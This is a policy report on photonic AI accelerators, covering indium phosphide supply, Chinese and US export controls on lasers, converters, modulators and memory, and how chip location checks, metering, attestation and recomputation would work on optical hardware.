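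Laser production starts with a wafer of indium phosphide, called a substrate. Global Semi Research, an analyst newsletter, estimates that three companies supply more than 90% of substrates. Sumitomo Electric of Japan has about 42% of the market, and AXT, an American company whose factories are in China, has about 36%. *The indium phosphide squeeze*, an investor newsletter by abhayterminal, reports that fewer than 30% of crystals and wafers are usable and that laser makers need 12 to 18 months or longer to approve a new substrate. These figures are rough, since neither newsletter is an official source.

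China also leads in producing the raw material, indium. Index.vn's *China's indium phosphide export restrictions threaten AI data center supply chains* cites a US Geological Survey estimate that China produced about 70% of the world's indium in 2024. Korea Zinc is the largest single company, with about 11% of refined supply by abhayterminal's estimate.

China began to control exports of certain indium items on 4 February 2025, through Announcement No. 10 of its commerce ministry and customs administration. The official reasons are national security and international obligations such as non-proliferation, according to *MOFCOM, GAC announce decision on export controls of tungsten, other items* (2025) in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. Exporters must apply to the commerce ministry for a licence, but the measure does not ban exports (ChemLinked, *China imposes export control on dual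 use items related to tungsten*). Global Trade Alert's *China* (2025) lists the measure as in force, with no end date.

The ministry has been slow to issue permits. AXT said in January 2026 that it had received fewer than it expected and could not fill all its orders. The ministry approved a new batch of exports in late May, but *China's InP export relief falls short, suppliers race to secure 2027 supply* (Han, 2026) reports that suppliers said the relief was limited. Euronext's *China's control over indium phosphide exports threatens AI data centre rollout* reports that the average price of a 6-inch wafer has risen 250% since the controls began, to $5,000.

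For photonic accelerators, access to the substrate matters more than its price. A 6-inch wafer has an area of about 17,700 square millimetres. If each laser takes up 1 square millimetre and 30% of them work (both assumptions for illustration), the wafer yields about 5,300 working lasers, and the substrate costs about 94 cents for each. An accelerator with 64 lasers would need about $60 worth of substrate, which is a small sum for an AI processor, but a missing permit can stop production.

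AXT's revenue from indium phosphide reached $54.3 million in the third quarter of 2026, more than four times the figure a year earlier. According to Semiconductor Today's *AXT's revenue grows 162% year-on-year to record $73.4m in Q3*, all its customers were still on allocation, so they could not buy as much as they wanted. AXT also sold more to laser makers in China, and those sales need no export licence, so the growth does not show that exports have become easy. The export controls could therefore help Chinese laser makers catch up with foreign rivals.

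### Modulators, foundries and packaging

Designers can do without thin-film lithium niobate, because silicon modulators are also fast enough for inputs and barium titanate is another option. A shortage of lithium niobate wafers would therefore rule out some of the best designs but would not stop photonic computing.

US law controls fast modulators designed for analog signals, whatever their material, under entry 3A001.i (eCFR text of August 2026). For frequencies of 20 GHz and above, the entry covers a modulator that loses at most 3 dB and needs less than 3.3 volts to delay the light by half a cycle when measured at or below 1 GHz, or less than 5 volts when measured at higher frequencies. The inputs of a photonic accelerator are analog, so the entry probably covers its best modulators when a company exports them separately.

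Several manufacturers can make photonic chips. Tom's Hardware's *How optical interconnects and silicon photonics emerged as AI's next hot commodity* reports that CHIPX in Wuxi, China's first dedicated photonic chip factory, began mass-producing 6-inch wafers in 2025. Another Chinese company, Prinano, claims to make photonic chips by nanoimprint lithography, which presses the pattern into a coating on the wafer, but it has not disclosed important data on yield and volume. Moving a design to another foundry takes time because the dimensions and losses of optical components depend on the process, but no single foundry appears irreplaceable.

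Packaging connects the optical chip to its lasers, fibres and electronics. Counterpoint Research, a market research firm, regards heat removal, nanometre alignment and packaging yield as major barriers to making the newest optical modules for data centres. Chinese analysts cited by Tom's Hardware argue that Western suppliers would need years to replace China's capacity. Much of the expertise in packaging these modules should carry over to photonic accelerators, where poor alignment also wastes light. Packaging is therefore more likely to be a problem for China's competitors than for China.

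### Converters, memory and the host chip

Any accelerator that exchanges digital data with its optics needs analog-to-digital and digital-to-analog converters. US export rules in the eCFR control analog-to-digital converters with 8 or 9 bits if they take more than 1.3 billion samples a second, and those with 10 or 11 bits if they take more than 600 million. An 8-bit output converter in the 256-input array described earlier takes 10 billion samples a second, nearly eight times the 8-bit limit. The rule for digital-to-analog converters starts at 10 bits, so it does not cover the array's 8-bit input converters at any speed.

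The rule restricts the fastest designs, but designers can stay below these limits by accepting lower precision or speed. It does not cover 7-bit converters, and it counts each channel of a converter chip separately unless the channels take turns sampling the same signal. A chip with 256 channels that each take a billion 8-bit samples a second would therefore escape the control. That rate is higher than the clock speed of Lightmatter's processor, which runs at 500 million cycles a second.

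Building the converters into the control chip may not avoid the rule. Paragraph 3A001.a.14 covers integrated circuits that digitize analog signals and then store or process the results, with the same 8-bit limit. The 256-input array could therefore need a licence for China because of its converters, even if its optical arithmetic does not count under 3A090. In that case, the weaker entry 3A991.p would not apply. However, under a note in the list, a chip designed for a specific function in other equipment takes its status from that equipment, which could change the result.

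Chinese companies still depend on foreign suppliers for some fast mixed-signal electronics. According to Tom's Hardware, the Chinese module makers Innolight and Eoptolink use signal-processing chips from the American companies Broadcom and Marvell. Such chips typically contain fast converters. This is indirect evidence about photonic accelerators, which could use different or slower converters.

High-bandwidth memory is necessary only for models too large to keep on the chip, such as large language models. The Center for a New American Security's *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025) identifies South Korea as the country that controls this chokepoint. The US export control entry for this memory covers products that deliver more than 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre. A 100-square-millimetre stack exceeds that limit at just over 200 gigabytes a second,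 less than a hundredth of the bandwidth of a Rubin GPU. The entry excludes packages that contain both memory and logic if their main function is processing. A finished photonic accelerator with memory in its package would therefore fall under the rules for processors.

The host chip is easier to replace if an older process is good enough. A new US rule makes it harder for a Chinese company to get a more advanced one from abroad. Since 19 November 2026, foundries and packaging companies have needed a licence to transfer certain advanced chips for designers without approved or authorized status (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026). Chinese designers cannot obtain authorized status. A large 12-nanometre control chip like Lightmatter's would probably need a licence if a Chinese company ordered it, while a 28-nanometre chip probably would not.

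The same rule formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule and replaced the worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips with narrower requirements based on destination and on who uses a data centre's computing power.

### Whether photonics lets China avoid lithography controls

Some Chinese economists see photonics as a way past US export controls. CSIS quotes Chen Wenling, of a government-backed think tank, who said in 2023 that photonic chips could let China "change lanes and overtake". Yao Yang, then a dean at Peking University, reportedly predicted that they would eventually make electronic chips obsolete. The argument has five premises:

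1. Light can do most of the arithmetic in AI.
2. Photonic chips do not need the lithography machines that China lacks.
3. The electronics around them can also use older processes.
4. The combined system can match advanced electronic chips.
5. China can make or buy everything else the system needs.

The first premise is mostly true, because matrix multiplication dominates inference. But arithmetic is not the main limit when a model generates text for one user.

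The premise about lithography is the strongest. The president of Sintone, a Beijing company that planned a photonic production line, said that China could make photonic chips without EUV machines, and Chinese officials now say the same. The size of waveguides supports this claim, but photonic factories still need lithography, usually with DUV machines.

Lightelligence's chief executive, Yichen Shen, defended the third premise in 2020, saying that photonics let his company use 28-nanometre electronics to get the effect of 7-nanometre chips. Lightmatter's processor, which has 50 billion transistors and performs 65.5 trillion operations a second, gives reason to doubt this. Matching a B200 on 8-bit numbers would take about 69 such processors, with a total of 3.4 trillion transistors, more than 16 times the B200's roughly 208 billion. With 16-bit numbers, on which the B200 runs half as fast,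 the photonic system would still need about eight times as many transistors.

Those 12-nanometre transistors are easier for China to make than the B200's, but its factories would have to make far more of them. Future photonic processors with larger or faster arrays might need far fewer transistors per operation.

There is little evidence yet that photonic systems match advanced electronic chips in general AI work. CSIS cites developers' claims that PACE was 25 to 100 times as fast as a leading GPU on certain tasks, and that Tsinghua's chip was 3,000 times as fast on certain vision tasks. PACE's main results were for Ising problems, and Tsinghua's chip has mostly fixed connections, so neither result applies to large language models.

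China has indium, packaging capacity and a growing laser industry, but according to Tom's Hardware its leading module makers still buy laser components from Lumentum, Coherent and Mitsubishi Electric. Photonics does not relieve China's shortage of high-bandwidth memory.

To weaken the export controls, photonic accelerators would have to be better than the electronic chips China can already make, which run ordinary AI software. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, reported in April 2026 that SMIC had sold 7-nanometre chips since 2022, making them without EUV by exposing critical layers several times with immersion machines. This method is expensive. SMIC's 5-nanometre process may cost 40% to 50% more than TSMC's, and as few as 20% of the chips may work. Even so, the institute expects China to be able to make the 1.6 million processor dies that Huawei wants for 2026.

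CSIS is more cautious than the Chinese advocates. It expects photonics to complement electronics and thinks practical optical computing may be decades away. It also warns against assuming that lithography controls will permanently limit China's chip industry. That warning is reasonable, but photonics is not currently a promising way around the controls for large language models. It is more promising for narrow tasks with small or fixed networks, which need less memory and fewer control circuits.

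### China's photonic computing programme

China's 14th Five-Year Plan, its main economic plan for 2021 to 2025, called for national laboratories in fields including photonics. In February 2023, an optics physicist addressed a Politburo study session on scientific self-reliance. CSIS treats his talk as highly circumstantial evidence of interest in photonics, because the government published no account of what he said.

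The Shanghai Key Laboratory of Integrated Photonic Computing Chips and Systems opened at Shanghai Jiao Tong University on 10 June 2026. Jiang reports in *Facing US chip curbs, China launches photonics lab to power AI* that the lab will work on chip architectures, optical components, silicon photonics, algorithms and commercial applications.

Lightelligence is the university's partner in the laboratory. CSIS had described it as a US-based company with Chinese funding, but The Next Web's *China opens its first photonic computing lab as it bets on light* (2026) places it in Shanghai. Its shares rose about 380% on their first day of trading in Hong Kong in April 2026. The company claims to be the first to deploy hybrid optical-electronic computing on a large scale, but nobody has independently verified this claim.

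Shanghai officials say several science and technology programmes jointly fund photonic computing. The laboratory's director, Zou Weiwen, calls photonic computing an important route to more computing power, but acknowledges that it faces fundamental scientific challenges and lacks mature software and algorithms.

Most estimates of China's strength in photonics describe optical links, which have a large market. The research firm Counterpoint estimates that Chinese companies ship nearly two-thirds of the world's optical transceivers, the modules that convert data into light and back, and earn about 60% of the revenue from those for data centres, according to Tom's Hardware. Innolight alone earns 27%, and the American company Coherent earns 17%. TrendForce, another research firm, puts China's share of optical module output at 56%, according to a headline on I-Connect007. The figures for China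 differ partly because they measure shipments, revenue and output.

These shares show that China can package lasers, modulators and detectors in large numbers, but not that it leads in photonic computing. Quinn's *China, the FCC, and the Logic of Transceivers* describes a supply chain in which China dominates the raw materials and the finished modules, while Western companies are strong in the parts in between. A photonic accelerator made in China would probably depend on Western companies for similar parts, and also on foreign suppliers for high-bandwidth memory.

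### Controls on computing and controls on data links

In October 2024, the leaders of the US House Select Committee on the CCP asked the Commerce Department to examine China's silicon photonics industry. Their *Letter to Secretary of Commerce Encouraging Restrictions of Advanced Photonic Semiconductor Technology* (2024) warned that photonics could make the October 2022 export controls moot. They asked how serious the national security threat was, what state the US industry was in, and what resources the department needed to assess the technology. They also suggested investigating leading Chinese photonics companies, especially those designing equipment for the country's second photonic production line.

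The letter says some experts believe photonic chips could compute 1,000 times as fast as existing electronic ones. Chen had used a similar figure in 2023. Neither the committee's summary nor the remarks CSIS quotes specify a task for which this would be true. The letter was a request with no legal force, and the US does not appear to have adopted an export control specifically for photonic computing since then.

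Allied governments have focused their export controls on lithography. The American Enterprise Institute reports that the Netherlands has barred exports of EUV machines to China since 2019 and requires licences for advanced immersion machines. In September 2024 the Netherlands extended its controls to more immersion machines and to measurement and inspection tools. Japan also controls related equipment. CNAS found in December 2025 that most Chinese buyers could still obtain the less advanced immersion machines. The Dutch controls, which do not single out photonics, affect it mainly by making advanced host chips harder to produce in China.

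Both think tanks want ASML to stop servicing immersion machines in China. These machines need maintenance about every six months, so a halt would affect photonic factories that use them. Allied states also have controls on items closer to photonic computing, because the US entries on converters and modulators largely follow the Wassenaar list.

Reuters reported in August 2026 that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecommunications regulator, was drafting a ban on new models of Chinese optical transceivers. Officials cited data theft, malware and disruption of service, concerns that have little to do with computing. Quinn finds only disruption plausible, since data-centre operators usually encrypt data before it reaches the transceiver. The measure was still a draft in September.

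| Measure | Status | Effect on photonic computing | Effect on data links |
|---|---|---|---|
| US limits on converters | in force | restrict the fastest designs | restrict some fast equipment |
| US limits on modulators | in force | restrict fast, efficient inputs | restrict some analog links |
| US limits on high-bandwidth memory | in force | restrict systems for large language models | little |
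| US foundry rule | in force since November 2026 | restricts advanced host chips for Chinese designers | little |
| Dutch lithography controls | in force | restrict host chips made in China | little |
| Chinese licences for indium items | in force | delay lasers for companies outside China | large |
| FCC ban on new Chinese transceivers | draft in September 2026 | almost none | large |

A government that wanted to slow photonic computing in China would therefore achieve more by controlling memory, fast converters and host chips than by controlling the optics. Most of these controls already exist to restrict electronic chips and military equipment.

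China's indium controls mostly affect data links, which use most of the indium-based lasers, but they could also hurt photonic computing companies outside China. Those companies must compete for lasers with much larger buyers. NVIDIA has reportedly committed $4 billion to Coherent and Lumentum to secure supplies, and Euronext reports that Lumentum has sold its entire output through 2028.

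## Monitoring computation on photonic hardware

Hardware-based monitoring applies after a chip changes hands, whereas export controls apply before. Monitoring proposals combine five functions that rely on different parts of the hardware, so a photonic accelerator could support only some of them.

| Function | What it establishes | What carries it on an electronic chip | In a photonic accelerator |
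|---|---|---|---|
| Locating | where the chip is | a secret key and a circuit that signs replies | possible in the control electronics, not in the optics |
| Metering | how much the chip computes | activity counters and power sensors | counting works at the converters; power readings reveal less |
| Attesting | which software, settings and model the chip used | the same key, plus circuits that measure the software | works for the digital part; the optics need a separate test |
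| Recomputing | whether a result came from the declared computation | arithmetic that gives the same answer each time | possible, but noise widens the tolerance |
| Detecting from outside | whether a large computing site exists | power use, heat and buildings | still works, perhaps with a weaker power signal |

The last column is an inference from how the hardware works. The literature on monitoring deals with GPUs and similar digital chips and appears to contain almost nothing about photonic ones. For example, Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) criticizes US policy for relying too heavily on hardware, citing smuggling, more efficient algorithms and the growing importance of spreading AI through society. It does not mention non-electronic computing hardware.

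### Locating a chip

CSET compared five ways to check where an exported chip is: inspecting it in person, by mail or by video, tracking it with inventory software, and geolocating it. Tavenner (2026) reports in *Should We Track AI Chips?* that only in-person inspection and ping-based location verification, a form of geolocation, met all four of CSET's criteria, which were that a method be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than pings did.

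In a ping-based check, a trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its secret key and returns it, and the server times the round trip. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives after 2 milliseconds came from at most about 200 kilometres away. Beijing is about 4,500 kilometres from Singapore, so a round trip between them would take at least 45 milliseconds by fibre. Congestion can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but the speed of light limits how close it can seem.

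IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* finds that checking a chip's location by signal round-trip time could be done with software alone and at relatively low cost. It also finds the method much less precise than GPS but harder to falsify. A CSET estimate, cited in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), puts its accuracy at about 20 miles at best, or about 0.3 milliseconds of round-trip time. That is enough to identify a country, except near a border.

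A photonic accelerator can store a key and sign replies however it does its arithmetic, as long as it has a digital circuit for these tasks. The optics can't do them because they have no memory for the key and no logic for the signature. The control chips in Lightmatter's and Lightelligence's processors have ample room for such a circuit.

The check therefore locates the electronics, and it locates the optics only if nobody can separate the two. They are hard to separate when the maker has bonded the optical array to its control chip, but much easier to separate in a free-space system, where the lenses and panels are replaceable parts with many ordinary uses. For free-space systems, an authority would probably have to track the host electronics or inspect the site.

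### Location checks in law and in NVIDIA's software

In early December 2026, the United States was close to requiring location checks by law. Members of the House of Representatives introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and a committee approved an amended version 42–0 (The Lobby News, *Chip Security Act*, 2025). By November 2026 the Senate had put the measure into its version of the annual defence bill, although the administration had not endorsed it (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026). On 3 December the last committee chairman whose approval was needed agreed to include it in the final bill (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). Congress had not yet passed the bill.

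The bill's sponsor published a detailed version in June, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026). It would give the Commerce Department one year to require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered product sent abroad, meaning a reliable way to verify whether someone has illegally diverted it. The mechanism could be an on-site audit, a regular declaration by a trustworthy company that all its chips are accounted for, or a ping-based check. The department could choose different mechanisms for different regions and companies. The final text may differ, but Eastland's sources describe the changes as minimal.

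Whether the law would apply to a photonic accelerator depends mainly on the accelerator's export classification. The original bill, the US House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), covers products classified under 3A090, 4A090 and two related entries, but not 4A004, the entry for optical computers. A 2025 draft on the House Rules Committee website adds "substantially similar" classifications, but it is unclear whether 4A004 would qualify. A hybrid photonic chip would be covered if it fell under 3A090, but the word "digital" leaves that unclear.

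Huizenga's version does not direct the department to require a location mechanism that involves physical changes to the hardware. The exporter of a photonic accelerator whose electronics lacked a signing key would therefore probably rely on audits or declarations. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that the bill calls for "periodic" audits, which need not be unannounced, and that the main deadline has grown from 180 days to a year. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but both points follow from the wording. If the bill became law in December 2026, chips might not need a mechanism until December 2027.

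The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, says NVIDIA's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). NVIDIA has not confirmed his account.

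NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring service for data-centre GPUs introduced in 2025, can already do part of the job. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* described it then as optional. On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require the software at "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that the service monitors more than 100,000 GPUs and that NVIDIA will continue to check customers' sites in person. Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025.

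NVIDIA's service infers a GPU's location from server data and network delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Voltgrid News reports that NVIDIA has given no start date for the requirement, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that it has disclosed no penalties for customers who don't comply. The service supports only NVIDIA hardware, so a photonics company would have to build an equivalent.

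### Metering use

The Chip Security Act would help officials find diverted chips but not disable them. Foster plans a stricter bill next year that would require advanced processors to have a licence to operate, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). Kulp, Gonzales and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, had already proposed chips that stop working without a valid licence in *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (2024). If a licence allows only a certain amount of computation, the chip also needs a meter to measure how much it has performed.

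Electronic chips already collect most of the data a meter would need. NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence service records each GPU's power, utilization and memory bandwidth, among other things, and NVIDIA has published the data collection program's code so that customers can inspect it. But NVIDIA designed the service to help operators run data centres efficiently, and a regulator would need stronger assurance that the readings are complete and unaltered.

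The natural place to meter a photonic accelerator is at its converters. Each input vector that enters a 256 × 256 array accounts for 65,536 MACs, so the control chip could count the vectors and multiply by that number. If the light passes through several layers before the system digitizes it, the multiplier has to include the MACs from every layer. A noisy 4-bit operation would count the same as a precise one unless the rules weighted them differently.

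Power readings are a poorer guide to whether photonic hardware is computing than they are for GPUs, because lasers and heaters draw power even when no data arrives. In the 64-input array from the section on conversion, the lasers draw 7.1 watts and the heaters that hold the 4,096 weights draw 1.3 milliwatts each, for a constant total of 12.4 watts. At 10 billion inputs a second and 1 picojoule per conversion, the converters add about 1.3 watts. If the lasers and heaters stayed on, power would fall by only about 9% when the array stopped computing, not counting memory and control circuits. Power readings would show much more clearly when the hardware was computing if its weights needed no holding power and its lasers switched off between jobs.

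### Attesting what a chip ran

Attestation is a signed statement from a chip about its own software and settings. On Blackwell GPUs, it relies on a private key that NVIDIA burns into the silicon at manufacture. NVIDIA states that software, firmware and the host computer never have access to this key. When Fleet Intelligence checks a GPU, the chip measures its own firmware and configuration and signs the measurements. An NVIDIA server compares the measurements with the expected values and returns a pass or fail. The checks run daily or on demand, and are available only for Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips.

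Passing the check shows that the GPU is genuine and its firmware is unaltered, but not which model it ran. To show which model ran, a trusted part of the system would also have to record a digital fingerprint of the weights and the program. Aarne, Fist and Withers (2024) note in the CNAS report *Secure, Governable Chips* that many chips already have much of the functionality needed for this kind of governance. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* adding a separate processor that monitors how an accelerator is used and checks this against agreed rules. A tamper-resistant enclosure would protect both the processor and the accelerator.

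The digital part of a photonic accelerator could sign the weights it received, the settings it sent to the optics and the results that came back. But the signature would not confirm that the optics applied those settings. On a GPU, the stored weight is the number that enters the multiplication, whereas in an optical array the effective weight is a physical transmission or phase, which may differ from the requested setting because of drift, crosstalk or a faulty heater.

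The settings are also harder to verify. NVIDIA can use the same expected values for every GPU of one type with the same firmware, but a photonic accelerator needs calibration tables specific to each chip, which change when the operator recalibrates it. A verifier therefore cannot compare these tables with a single reference list.

One solution would be to test the optics directly by sending light into one input at a time and measuring the outputs, which give the matrix column by column. An array with 256 inputs needs 256 tests, which take about 26 nanoseconds at 10 billion tests a second. Averaging 100 repetitions would reduce the random noise tenfold and take 2.6 microseconds, less than the time a heater needs to settle. The detectors must be able to read both positive and negative values, as they do in microring banks. The control chip could run this test after loading each set of weights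 and cryptographically sign the result.

A tamper-resistant enclosure would have to protect the optics as well, including the path from a laser outside the chip. This seems practical for a processor in a single package. Lens systems are larger and need access for alignment and repair, so a seal might have to cover the whole server.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) describes six largely independent approaches, so that verification does not rely on a single mechanism. They include security features built into chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and personnel-based measures such as whistleblower programmes. Whistleblower programmes do not depend on the hardware, and a device that records the digital data entering and leaving an accelerator would work with photonic hardware too, as long as that data remains electronic at the boundary.

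### Checking a result by recomputation

A verifier can also repeat part of a computation on trusted hardware and compare the results. This works best when the arithmetic is exactly repeatable. Fakti's *AI's "DNA" reveals China's secrets* describes an example in which the researcher Will Depue analysed the published weights of Chinese AI models. A model's initial weights come from a pseudorandom procedure whose output depends partly on the type of GPU, and traces of those weights can survive training. Using a Blackwell B300, Depue reproduced 445 complete rows of one model's initial weights bit for bit. An older H100 gave different values.

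Depue reportedly tested the method on 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and it was right each time. The method concerns the start of training. Inference leaves a model's weights unchanged, so they contain no trace of later use on a photonic accelerator.

Checking inference is harder even on GPUs. Rounding makes the result of a long sum depend on the order of the additions, which can change with batch size or software, so two honest runs may differ slightly. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by comparing each token with the prediction of a trusted reference that uses the same random seed. The paper reports that 300 tokens or fewer are enough to detect that a provider has secretly compressed a model to 4 bits.

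Results from honest runs differ much more on photonic hardware. If shot noise limits a full-strength result to 8 effective bits, its standard deviation is 0.4%. A verifier who compares the result with an exact digital calculation and allows three standard deviations needs a tolerance of 1.2%. If the verifier compares it with another optical run instead, the tolerance must be 1.7%, because both results contain noise. At 4 effective bits, the tolerance against a digital reference is about 19%, which is wide enough for many different computations to pass.

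The test that Karvonen and colleagues propose would therefore need a new baseline. Even with an honest operator, a photonic accelerator can differ from the reference about as much as a model compressed to 4 bits does, particularly when the accelerator's errors are large compared with a typical sum. With thresholds set for GPUs, the test could flag honest operators as cheating.

The tolerance also depends on which values the verifier compares. If the errors in each layer are independent and neither grow nor shrink as they pass through the network, the final error after 80 layers is about nine times that of one layer. The verifier can avoid this build-up by checking each layer separately, starting from its recorded inputs. For generated text, the verifier should check each token using the recorded text before it. Otherwise a single different token would make everything after it seem wrong.

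For a model with 80 layers that each receive 8,192 numbers per token, recording the layer inputs takes about 0.66 megabytes per token at 8 bits per number. To save space, an operator could keep the inputs for a random sample of tokens, and the verifier would recompute only those tokens.

*Statistical tests.* A single output that matches its expected value within a wide tolerance is weak evidence, but a verifier can combine thousands of outputs. If the noise in each output has standard deviation σ, and running a different model would typically change each output by δ = σ/10, no single output could reveal the change.

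If the verifier suspects a particular alternative, such as a compressed version of the declared model, it can compute both and test which one the results follow. A separation of five standard deviations then takes about

n = 25 × (σ/δ)² = 2,500 outputs

which is fewer than one layer with 4,096 outputs produces for a single token. If the verifier has no particular alternative in mind, it can only check whether the results scatter more than the noise explains. That takes about

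n = 50 × (σ/δ)⁴ = 500,000 outputs

or about 122 tokens from the same layer. This is still cheap, but the change adds only 1% to the variance, so the verifier would have to know the normal variance to well within 1%. Noise that changes with temperature or the age of the laser would make this impossible. Testing for named alternatives is therefore much more robust on photonic hardware.

Both formulas assume independent random errors. Each chip also has fixed errors, which more data does not remove, so the choice of reference matters. An exact digital calculation adds no noise but does not include the chip's fixed errors. A second photonic chip of the same design adds noise and has different fixed errors, which makes it a poor reference. Rerunning the work on the original chip would cancel the fixed errors if the chip had not drifted, but would require access to the chip and trust in it.

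The best reference may be a digital model of the individual chip. Fischer and colleagues describe using such models, called digital twins, to train networks before loading them onto physical hardware. They warn of a "reality gap", because a model leaves out some of the real device's noise, tolerances and nonlinearities. A verifier could measure the chip with test inputs, build the twin from the results and compare the chip's later outputs with the twin's. The twin would need to be updated whenever the chip drifted or the operator recalibrated it, and each update would have to be trustworthy.

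A verifier might use a chip's fixed errors to confirm that a result came from that chip, because the errors differ from chip to chip in a pattern that would be difficult to copy. This would help link the optics to the control electronics whose location a ping establishes. The method would work only if the pattern stayed recognizable after months of use, and there is little evidence that it would.

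### Detecting a site from outside

An outside observer can look for the power supply, cooling equipment and buildings that a large data centre needs. Nearly all the electricity a data centre uses ends up as heat, whether it computes with transistors or with light. If optics used far less energy, however, a data centre would need less power and cooling for the same computation and would be harder to detect.

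Suppose arithmetic takes half of a 100-megawatt site's power and optics reduce that part tenfold. The site then draws

50 + 50/10 = 55 megawatts

More generally, the remaining power is P × (1 − f + f/k), where P is the original power, f is the share used for arithmetic, and k is the factor by which optics reduce arithmetic's power use. Even if optical arithmetic used no energy, the site would still draw 50 megawatts for memory, networks, cooling and everything else.

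Arithmetic probably uses less than half of a facility's energy. The eight GPUs in NVIDIA's B200 server account for more than half of its maximum power, but that includes their memory and the movement of data within them. *LightCode* gives 70 femtojoules per MAC for a GPU's arithmetic alone, which is about 24% of the roughly 290 femtojoules per MAC for the whole Rubin facility. When a model generates text for one user, arithmetic uses less than 4% of the combined energy for memory and arithmetic.

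| Share of power used for arithmetic | Site power if optics reduce it tenfold | Site power if arithmetic is free |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55 MW | 50 MW |
| 24% | 78 MW | 76 MW |
| 4% | 96 MW | 96 MW |

A site of any of these sizes would still need a major grid connection or its own power plant, so photonics would not hide it. The effect would be greater for smaller sites near the lowest power level an observer can detect. If that level were 10 megawatts, a photonic site just below it could do the work of an 18-megawatt electronic site, assuming a 50% share.

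Photonics would also make it harder to estimate how much computation a known site performs. An operator could use the saved power to run more hardware and do 1.8 times as much work with the same 100 megawatts. An observer who assumed that the site used GPUs would underestimate its capacity by that factor. For now, the observer is more likely to overestimate it, because Lightmatter's processor uses several times as much energy per MAC as a B200.

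Purchases are another external sign of a photonic computing site, but orders for lasers and modulators would be weak evidence because data links use the same parts in far larger numbers. Orders for high-bandwidth memory would probably be more informative if the site ran large language models.

### Chips that run only one network

Chips with permanently fixed weights, such as diffractive plates and the University of Sydney's patterned structures, offer a kind of assurance that programmable chips can't.

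Attestation of a passive photonic chip, whose matrix is fixed by its design, could take place largely at the factory. An authority could examine the network once, approve the design file, and then check that each finished chip matches it. Test inputs would reveal later damage or substitution. Metering use and verifying location would still depend on attached electronics or inspections, because a passive chip has no counter or cryptographic key.

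The assurance that fixed weights provide applies only to the optics. In Tsinghua's 2023 system, for example, changing the electronic part could change the task. Fischer and colleagues describe reservoir computing, in which a physical system stays fixed and only a simple output layer is trained. The same fixed optics can therefore serve many purposes. Regulators who wanted to treat fixed-weight chips more leniently would have to approve the whole system, including any part the owner can retrain.

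Permanent weights also create problems for governance. If an authority later decides that a network is dangerous, nobody can update or revoke it remotely, so the authority would have to recover the chips. Whoever holds a chip may also be able to measure its weights with the same test inputs that a verifier would use, so exporting the chip could amount to exporting the model.

These questions currently concern small networks for tasks such as image recognition, because existing fixed-weight chips are far too small for a large language model. Developers also replace their language models often, and each new version would need new fixed-weight chips.
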